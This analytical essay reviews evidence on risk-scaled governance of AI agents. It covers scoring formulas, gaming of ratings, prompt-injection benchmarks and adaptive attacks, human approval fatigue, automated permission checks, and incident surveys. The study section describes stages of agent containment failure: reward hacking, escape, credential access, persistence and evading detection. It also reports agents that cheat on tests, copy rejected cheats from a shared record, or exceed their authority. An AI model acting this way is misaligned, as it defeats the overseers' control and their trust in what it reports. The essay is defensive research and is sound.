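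How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, the pattern Cox had identified as dangerous. The table's low-risk category included risks that differed 1,000-fold. But the table ranked the real infections' categories correctly, and the researchers had to generate artificial data points to produce the misranking Cox predicted. They recommend using such tables to inform decisions without dictating them.

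Their table also had an advantage over most agent ratings, because each step in frequency meant roughly a tenfold increase. A company can do the same for agents by defining each rating as a range of dollars or failures per year. If every step is tenfold, adding the ratings ranks agents by risk in roughly the right order, because each extra point in the total means ten times the risk. Assigning these ratings is difficult, however, because few companies know how often their agents fail.

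Another fix is to let one bad rating decide the tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, and a single 2 rules out the low tier. In the paper's example, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is classified as high-risk because it handles regulated data.

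This rule keeps an average from hiding a serious danger, but it also makes most agents look dangerous. Of seven example agents, Liu and colleagues rate four high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. If nearly all of a company's agents end up in the top tiers, the company has something close to an expensive uniform baseline.

The rule also can't correct a wrong rating. In one of the seven examples, Liu and colleagues rate an agent that makes purchases and payments 1 for its authority to act, which they define as "read-only or advisory". They define a 3 as full authority to execute transactions. A rating of 3 would move the agent from medium to high.

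The choice of weights can have an equally large effect. *Recursive Governance* (2026) multiplies impact by autonomy and combines the result with a score for access to tools:

**Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access**

Impact is scored up to 10, autonomy up to 5 and tool access up to 20, and any total below 15.2 falls in the lowest-risk tier. Tool access adds at most 8 points to the total, so it can't lift an agent out of that tier by itself. An agent with the highest impact and the widest access scores only 14 if its autonomy is 1, so it would get the lightest controls.

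Braband proposes choosing controls without a total score. Every system starts with protection against accidents and casual misuse. The company then considers possible attacks one at a time and strengthens any protection that is too weak. This combines a uniform minimum with scaling and gives the company a specific reason for each extra control. It also takes more work than multiplying four numbers, which may explain why so many organisations use multiplication instead.

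### How attackers and owners respond

Even accurate ratings can mislead once attackers respond to them. If the retailer checks only refunds of $200 or more, a fraudster who learns this will claim $190. Cox's *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) criticises formulas that treat the chance of an attack as a fixed number, because intelligent attackers adapt to defences.

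Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who can strike target A, with a 30% chance of success, or target B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would cut deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut them to 200,000 at either target. B looks like the obvious target, so a simple risk ranking puts all the protection there.

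But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then chooses B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which has its 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is:

- **Protecting only B:** 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- **Protecting both:** 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Spreading the protection saves more lives, even though B is the likelier target. The advantage is only about 7%, and it disappears if the attacker can't learn much beforehand, in which case B is certain to be the target. Attackers can often test a public chatbot as many times as they like, which favours spreading some protection across the lower tiers of AI agents.

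Owners also have an incentive to rate their agents lower, because a lower rating means cheaper controls and faster approval. Suppose a high rating would cost the retailer $50,000 a year in extra controls and prevent $80,000 a year in expected losses, $30,000 of them to the retailer and $50,000 to customers whose data leaked. The controls would be worth having overall, but the retailer would gain $20,000 a year by rating the agent lower. This can happen without anyone lying, because when a rating is a matter of judgement, the person making it can settle every doubtful case in favour of the cheaper rating.

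A company can also change the system to fit a lower category. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that companies may split up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay below regulatory thresholds without reducing the harm much. The retailer could divide its refund agent into one that judges complaints and another that sends payments. The first can't spend money and the second never reads customers' messages, so each looks safer than the original, but a customer who manipulates the first agent's judgement can still get a payment. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which doesn't help if every member has a low rating.

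*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes two defences against this kind of gaming. A system has to pass a separate test on each dimension, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Every score also needs supporting evidence such as logs, which would make it harder to claim an approval step that doesn't exist. This works best if someone other than the owner checks the evidence, but those checks use up some of the reviewers' time that scaling was supposed to save.

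An honest rating can also become wrong later. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can become unsafe while staying within its permissions, because a model update or a change in its inputs alters what it does. They also describe actions that are harmless individually but may be harmful together. For example, a control that checks each transfer separately would approve five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same account, even though the series may be an attempt to stay under a reporting threshold.

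The evidence cited on how fast agents change is thin but relevant. In a simulation of 847 workflows, agents' success at their tasks fell by 42%, and the decline typically started after 73 interactions. Failing at a task is different from being dangerous, but if risky behaviour developed anywhere near as fast, an annual review would come far too late. Marín and Chaudhary propose software that monitors agents for such changes and can tighten their limits automatically. They have built a version but have not yet measured how well it works.

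### Why incidents can rise while a framework works

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and 4 incidents per 100 agents a year, or 40 in total. It adopts a framework that halves the rate to 2 per 100 while it triples its agents to 3,000, and the next year it has 60 incidents. The count rose by half even though the framework worked, because without it there would have been 120. To keep the count at 40, the framework would have had to cut the rate by two-thirds.

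Conversely, the incident count can fall even if the framework does nothing. For example, if the company got rid of half its agents, incidents would drop from 40 to 20.

The framework may also contribute to the growth in the number of agents. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that companies fast-track low-risk systems, and a company with a quick approval process will probably deploy more of them. Each agent could then be safer while the company has more incidents than it would have had without the framework. The company might still be better off if the extra agents are useful enough.

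The overall incident rate can also rise even if every agent becomes safer. Suppose 900 of the original 1,000 agents are low-risk, with 2 incidents per 100, and the other 100 are high-risk, with 22 per 100. That gives 18 + 22 = 40 incidents, as before. The framework halves both rates, to 1 and 11 per 100, but the company expands mainly into risky work and now has 1,500 agents of each kind. They have 15 + 165 = 180 incidents, so the overall rate rises from 4 per 100 to 6. Comparing rates within each tier would show the improvement, as long as the company hadn't moved agents between tiers.

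### A simulation of agent containment

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs and counts the outcomes. They built it after AI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In the model, five things must all happen before an agent harms an outside organisation:

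1. **Reward hacking:** the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score.
2. **Escape:** it gets outside the area its operators assigned to it.
3. **Usable access:** it finds a password or other means of acting there.
4. **Persistence:** it keeps that access long enough to use it.
5. **Failed detection:** nobody notices and stops it before it does harm.

A formula gives the probability of each step. More capable agents are more likely to succeed at the first four steps, and better controls make the last four less likely. The table shows one case calculated by hand, using the study's formulas and inputs close to its averages.

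| Step | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 37% | 37% |
| Escape | 51% | 34% |
| Usable access | 45% | 25% |
| Persistence | 31% | 21% |
| Failed detection | 74% | 33% |
| All five | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The biggest improvement in any one step is a little over half, but the chance of all five steps happening falls by about 89% because the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. This is the mathematical argument for defence in depth, which means using several controls so that an attack has to get past all of them.

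The full study ran the model 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls. With weak controls, 2.498% of runs ended in an incident. Strong network isolation alone reduced this to 1.868%, and strong monitoring alone to 1.093%. With strong isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation together, the rate was 0.301%, 88% lower than with weak controls.

Ozer and colleagues describe the numbers in their formulas as "judgments, not estimates". To see how much these judgments mattered, they randomly changed each one by up to 25% in either direction, and repeated this 300 times. Layered controls ranked first every time, with reductions of 74% to 98%.

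This test can't show that the controls help, because the model is built on the assumption that they do. Changing a number by 25% can make a control more or less effective, but never useless or harmful. The layered version had the strongest setting for every control, so it was bound to come first, barring random noise. The test does show that the size of the benefit doesn't depend on exact figures.

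The model also treats failures as mostly independent, but Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that one misconfiguration could weaken several controls at once. If the same administrator account manages the network rules, the passwords and the monitoring, an agent that gains access to it can defeat all three. Adding layers would then have a smaller benefit than in the simulation.

The study by Ozer and colleagues does not test whether scaling controls to risk works better than applying them uniformly. It compares layered controls with fewer controls, with no limit on cost, so its results support adding protection but do not show where to put it. In its simulations, however, the benefit of monitoring varied with the agents' capability. Among the least capable fifth of agents, no incidents occurred at any level of monitoring. Among the most capable fifth, 6.2% of runs with the weakest monitoring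 ended in an incident, compared with about 4% with better monitoring. Ozer and colleagues conclude that monitoring should increase with an agent's capability. That follows if capability matters as much as their formulas assume, but a model with different formulas could support using the same monitoring for all agents.

A simulation like this can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Someone who believes that layers fail together can add that to the model and see how far the 88% falls. Checking the assumptions themselves requires measurements from outside the model, which Ozer and colleagues suggest getting from controlled security tests and anonymised incident records. For example, a test of how often real agents escape with and without network isolation could produce a result to replace one of the judgments.

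## Experiments on individual controls

Tests on working agents can replace some of the guesses in a simulation. Researchers usually count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes. The second count matters because an agent that refuses every request would stop the attacks but complete no tasks.

### Filters and access limits

AgentDojo is a widely used test set for prompt injection. It simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to evaluate a defence, counts 949 pairs, 560 of them in office software. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, even if it also finishes the user's task.

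A small test in *CT0* (2026) shows why both successful attacks and completed tasks need to be counted. It used 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when not under attack. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13, a drop of over 40%. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. The two guards would look similar if only attacks were counted.

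Tests with fixed attacks can overstate how well a filter works, because real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, first with AgentDojo's standard attack and then with attacks adapted to each defended agent. On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 28% against a filter called PIGuard. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

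Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better. Progent applies least privilege by limiting which tools the agent can use and how. DRIFT also restricts tools, but relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini under adapted attacks, but the costs for PIGuard, ProtectAI and Progent are ranges across models.

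| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | Baseline |
| PIGuard (filter) | 28.0% | Down by a quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 15.4% | Down by a quarter to a half |
| Progent (access limits) | 7.7% | Down by up to 7 points |
| DRIFT (access limits and a model's judgement) | 6.4% | Down by 18 points |

Two other designs, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from and keep untrusted material away from consequential actions. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 points.

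The benefit of a control also depends on the model. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model. Adding DRIFT still cut the share of tasks the model completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. A company using that model would lose about a third of the agent's completed tasks and gain little protection, at least against the standard attack.

### Human approval

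Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so careful reviewers would approve most of them too. To measure how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

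Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests after facing many of them. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check.

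Two independent studies found higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing.

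| Study | Harmful or unauthorised requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 14% |

People refused more in the studies where bad requests were common. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants and types of harm, so frequency may not fully explain the difference. Dangerous requests are rare in most real work, so Anthropic's setup is the most realistic of the three in that respect.

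Fatigue can't explain all the misses, since even early in a session Anthropic's testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised an agent, then had 303 people use it for realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

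Requiring approval only for risky actions, as risk-scaled frameworks do, reduces the number of requests, which should reduce fatigue but does not address automation bias, the excessive trust that reviewers have from the first request. If Anthropic's figures are typical, eliminating fatigue would raise reviewers' catch rate only from 5% to 17%.

Yan's study allows a rough test of whether people review actions more carefully when they get fewer approval requests. One group was asked to approve all 18 actions. Another was asked about only 10 that a model had selected, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. The second group refused slightly fewer of those seven (53.9% compared with 59.6%), so fewer requests didn't seem to make people more attentive, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. The screening did reduce the time spent on approvals by about 15%, with little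 or no loss of protection.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions the agent asked about. The share of unauthorised actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower under these rules than when people had to approve every action. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little.

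Giving people better information seems to help more than sending them fewer requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt with a short description, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. Unsafe approvals fell to 24.2% in another version, which organised the same facts as the log around a summary of what the action would do. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each version.

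Because the extra information takes time to read, the median decision took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. The same staff could therefore review only about half as many requests. Reviewers with the summary also approved a slightly smaller share of legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Instead of approving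 each step, they seem to watch the agent and intervene when something looks wrong. These figures don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes that way, and an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

### Automated checks

An automated check uses a second model to allow or block each action. Anthropic ran its check on the 1,053 commands it had shown to the testers, and the check blocked 937 (89%). The testers had refused 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both the check and a person's approval would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if those reviewers read more carefully than the testers did.

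A check can also block harmless work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the check, reports that this version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 simulated data leaks. The first stage alone would have missed only 1.8% of the leaks, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

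Anthropic also hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent, Codex, carried out 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated check. Anthropic's latest Claude models carried out 0.09% without a check, and the three models tested with Anthropic's check carried out none. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's check works, because the Claude models carried out almost no attacks without it.

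Independent researchers got much worse results with vaguer requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The requests often left out a rule the agent needed, such as whose files it could delete. Claude Code's permission check approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The checks also blocked some authorised actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the checks could distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions.

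The main problem was missing information. In 132 of the 143 cases, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything its tools had returned. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and reran the checks on the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

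This explains much of the gap between Anthropic's 89% and these results. Anthropic's test used clearly dangerous commands, whereas deleting a colleague's old files looks like ordinary cleanup unless the check has information on whose files are off limits. The added rules had an even larger effect on the agents themselves. In 384 new runs with the rules included, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

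Writing down what an agent may do was therefore an easy and effective control in this setting. The rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they had none of the gaps that a company's own rules probably would have. The experiment also did not test whether the rules would protect the checks from an attacker who adapts to them.

A check can also follow data through several steps. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies individual invoices into a report and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine by itself. Hossain and colleagues built a check that records what each file came from and blocks the sending step if it breaks the user's original restriction. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed tasks fell from 104 to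 100 in 120 ordinary runs. When the check had incomplete records and blocked whatever it couldn't verify, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, 76.7%.

### When agents see rejected work

Most of these tests count a blocked action as a success, but in a team of agents, a blocked action may still influence the other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

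In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating solutions. Each rejected solution stayed in a shared record that the next agent could read. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there, 59 (34%) cheated too. Rejecting cheats gave little protection against further attempts, and each new attempt is another chance for a reviewer to make a mistake.

Removing rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid did not test that. The result also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the conditions Vaid tested. The result gives companies that run teams of agents a reason to measure what agents do after a rejection, as well as how many bad actions the reviewer catches.

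### Evidence on scaling

Almost all of these experiments compare a control with no control or with another control. A few results are also relevant to whether controls should vary with autonomy and impact.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to the agent. Some requests specified the action, such as paying a particular bill, while others told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. With no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out 87.5% of standard attacks on the open-ended tasks, compared with 43% to 64% on the rest. This supports using autonomy in a risk rating, although the tasks may have differed in other ways.

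Autonomy also affected some controls more than others. With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded on 54.2% of open-ended tasks and 17.3% of fully specified ones. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the rate was at most 11% for every kind of task. A company that gives an agent more autonomy should therefore probably prioritize access limits over another filter. But on many open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information, so part of their protection came from removing the agent's ability to act.

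Codex's automated check shows a weakness of scaling controls to risk. It rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one of the runs with explicit rules, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. It approved these 16 despite their low authorisation ratings, usually because it treated them as small or reversible. That may be a reasonable compromise, depending on how much harm such actions do, but each one would count as a security incident because the agent exceeded its authority.

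Anthropic's check is scaled too. It lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, but examines actions that could do more damage, such as shell commands and web requests. Anthropic compared it with human approval, but not with a check on every action. None of these studies compared scaled controls with uniform controls that required the same resources.

### From the test to the workplace

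Test results can go out of date quickly as attackers and defenders respond to each other. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with simulated attacks and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The next attackers may find other weaknesses, which they have no reason to share.

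Benchmarks also leave out most organisational failures, because the researchers install each control correctly and keep it running. In a company, staff may leave an old credential active, connect an unreviewed tool or suspend approvals to meet a deadline. The data-tracking check that Hossain and colleagues tested assumes complete and trustworthy records, which a company with dozens of separate systems may not have.

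Users often turn controls off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. If a check stops 89% of dangerous commands but a quarter of sessions run without it, it would stop only about 67% overall, assuming those sessions are as risky as the rest. The figure could be much lower if people turn the check off for their most ambitious work.

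In these studies, researchers assigned controls to agents and approval screens to people. None of them assigned a whole framework to some organisations and withheld it from others. A large company could run a smaller version of such a trial by introducing a framework to its departments in random order and comparing their incident rates during the rollout. It would have to count incidents the same way in every department, including those still waiting for the framework.

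## Incident databases and company surveys

Without such trials, people who say frameworks reduce incidents rely mostly on public records of AI failures and surveys of companies. Both describe real workplaces, which laboratory tests can't. But public records cover only systems that failed, and surveys depend on companies to count their own incidents and judge their own governance.

### Monitoring in 480 public failures

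The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of AI failures and harms. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used it to check whether companies had certain safeguards in place when their systems failed. They took the safeguards from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

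The study began with 1,365 records and kept the 1,123 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and concerned governance after a system's release. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and removing scams, impersonations, copyright disputes and other marginal cases left 480. These include discrimination and unsafe products as well as privacy and security failures, so the study covers much more than security.

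Software then searched each record for signs of the safeguards. For example, words like "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. Mumtaz and colleagues leave it to future research to compare this automated coding with experts' judgements.

In 77.1% of the incidents, the software found no evidence of post-market monitoring, the maker's continued checks on how a system performs in use. This is weak evidence that monitoring was missing, because a news story about a chatbot's bad advice rarely describes the maker's monitoring plan. The study has a separate category for insufficient evidence but uses it unevenly. By its percentages, 370 incidents failed the monitoring test, 45 passed at least in part, and 65 were unclear. Yet the paper later lists monitoring systems as absent in 90.6% of cases, the figure you get by counting all 65 unclear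 incidents as failures. For the GDPR, by contrast, the study put 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents in the insufficient-evidence category.

Mumtaz and colleagues consider their most important result to be the link between compliance and who discovered the failure. Companies found only 24 of the 480 failures through their own monitoring, and 87.5% of those counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456, and only 5.3% of those counted as compliant. The paper concludes that a company that can afford only one measure should start with internal monitoring.

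The comparison is partly circular. The software judged whether a company complied with the monitoring duty by searching for words about monitoring and checking how the failure came to light. If a company found the failure through its own monitoring, that counted as evidence of compliance. Mumtaz and colleagues report a statistical test showing that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a circular measure would also produce such a gap. The gap was much smaller on the NIST measure, which also counts steps such as withdrawing the system, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

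Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because every system in the sample failed, including the 24 that their owners monitored. Faults that monitoring caught before they hurt anyone would rarely appear in the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

The label "non-compliant" is misleading too, because most of these companies had failed to do something that the EU AI Act did not yet require. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their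 own safety rules.

The paper ends by proposing its own risk-scaled framework. Systems at risk of safety failures or discrimination would get continuous monitoring and quarterly outside audits, while those with privacy or security risks would get an audit every six months. Mumtaz and colleagues justify the tiers by noting that non-compliance ranged from 60% to 87% across types of risk. Those rates indicate where public evidence of safeguards was scarcest, but extra safeguards might prevent more harm elsewhere. The tiers also leave out autonomy, so a chatbot that might leak an address and an agent that might leak a whole database could get the same controls.

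### What public databases leave out

Public databases don't count the systems that ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them. Suppose a database lists 10 failures by agents that act alone and 2 by agents that need approval. The table shows how these 12 records could support three different conclusions, depending on how many agents of each kind companies use.

| Agents acting alone | Agents needing approval | Failure rate, acting alone | Failure rate, needing approval | Approval seems |
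|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% | Very effective |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1% | 1% | Useless |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 4% | Harmful |

To compare tiers, researchers would also need to know each system's autonomy and which controls its owner had switched on. The main fields that Mumtaz and colleagues list for the AI Incident Database are sector, type of technology, severity, location, date and how the failure came to light. Other classification schemes linked to the database add some detail. The Agent Incident Registry sorts its records by autonomy, but it has no count of agents in use either.

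Incidents also have to become public to be recorded. A wrong refund may end up in a database if a customer posts a screenshot of it, but probably won't if an employee notices it in a log and corrects it. Companies that catch their own errors will therefore seem to have fewer of them, which makes it hard to tell whether their agents actually make fewer mistakes.

Security companies also compile incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that most of the harmful agent failures in their collection involved no attacker. But Cyera included only cases with damage and no attacker, so its collection can't show what share of incidents involve attacks or how often agents work without causing damage. Cyera also sells software to protect company data from such accidents, which gives it a reason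 to look for them.

The 188 cases are more useful as a checklist. A company could check which of its controls would have stopped each one. If its spending limits and approval steps would have stopped very few, it has found a weakness, even without knowing how likely each failure is.

### How many companies report an AI incident

Surveys have an advantage over the databases because they can include companies that had no incident. But their estimates of the share of companies that have had one range from 8% to 76%. The lowest comes from *State of AI trust in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, and the highest from Kroll, which sells security services. *AI Progress Hits Pause* (Apostol, 2025) describes a survey by AvePoint, a data-management company, with a result almost as high as Kroll's.

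Two other surveys give figures in between. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *The governance gap* reports a survey by Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* presents a survey that the investment firm ran with the research company NewtonX in March and April 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as an incident | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
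| McKinsey | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | AI-related incidents | About 8% |
| Jamf | 687 IT and security leaders at organisations that use Apple devices | AI-related security problems or unexpected costs | 22% |
| Georgian | 252 technical decision-makers at business-software companies | Errors caused by AI's false statements, rule violations, data leaks and prompt injection, in the past year | 55% |
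| AvePoint | 775 business leaders | AI-related data security incidents in the past year | 75% |
| Kroll | 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $50 million | Security incidents involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% |

Part of the gap between Georgian's 55% and Jamf's 22% comes from how the two surveys define an incident. In Georgian's survey, the most common incident was a hallucination (a false statement by an AI model) that caused a business error, which 40% of respondents reported. Only 17% reported a data leak, and 14% reported a prompt injection or a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Because some companies had both, the share with at least one of these security incidents must be between 17% and 31%. In Jamf's survey, 7.3% had only unexpected costs, which leaves about 15% with a security problem.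 The two surveys' results are therefore much closer when only security incidents are counted.

Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between surveys, since Kroll and AvePoint also asked about security and got figures several times higher. Kroll asked about two years instead of one and surveyed cybersecurity staff, who are likely to hear about more incidents than other managers. Many respondents may also count an employee pasting a customer's details into a chatbot, while others count only a confirmed breach. With differences this large, comparing a company that follows a framework with a survey's "industry average" is meaningless unless both counted the same kinds of incidents.

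Jamf's survey also found that 19.4% of organisations still exploring AI had had an incident, compared with 27.1% of those that had integrated it deeply into their work. Black Hat Middle East and Africa presents this as evidence that risk rises with deeper deployment. That is plausible, because more users and more connections create more chances for something to go wrong.

But only 10.3% of the organisations, or about 71, were in the deeply integrated group. About 19 of them had an incident, compared with 14 at the lower rate, and a difference of five organisations could easily be due to chance. The figures also include surprise bills, which become more common when a company uses AI more. Depth of deployment is also different from autonomy, because a company can build a chatbot into every department without letting it act on its own.

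### Governance at companies that had incidents

For IBM's latest *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. It asked each organisation about the costs of the breach and its security and AI governance. According to ComplexDiscovery, 68% of the organisations had no finished policy for governing AI, and 21% had experienced a security incident involving an AI model or application.

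Every organisation in the study had been breached, so the 68% figure is not evidence that missing policies lead to breaches. If 68% of organisations that escaped a breach also lacked a policy, that would suggest that having one made no difference. IBM would have to interview similar unbreached organisations to find out.

The survey is more informative about access controls. Of the organisations with an AI-related incident, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, meaning limits based on a person's role and more than one proof of identity at login. Among all 602, only 40% applied access controls to their AI models and data. From these percentages, it is possible to estimate the share with an AI incident in each group:

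| | Organisations | With an AI incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI access controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |
| AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |

The eightfold difference is much larger than any other in these surveys, and it fits with the experiments in which access limits stopped most attacks. It still needs caution because the calculation assumes that both questions used the same standard, and an organisation might say it has access controls but admit after a breach that they weren't "proper". Organisations that protect their AI probably also have better security in general, which could explain part of the difference. Even if the whole difference were real, it would be evidence for access controls alone, not for risk-scaled frameworks.

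Changes over time are even harder to interpret. In the previous edition, IBM (2025) found AI-related breaches at 13% of 600 organisations, so the share rose by 8 percentage points in a year. Over the same period, the share with a finished AI policy fell from 37% to 32%, and the share with strict approval processes for new AI systems fell from 45% to 38%. Weaker governance may not explain the rise in incidents, because Ponemon studies different organisations each year. The second year's organisations may also have used more AI, which would increase incidents even with the same controls.

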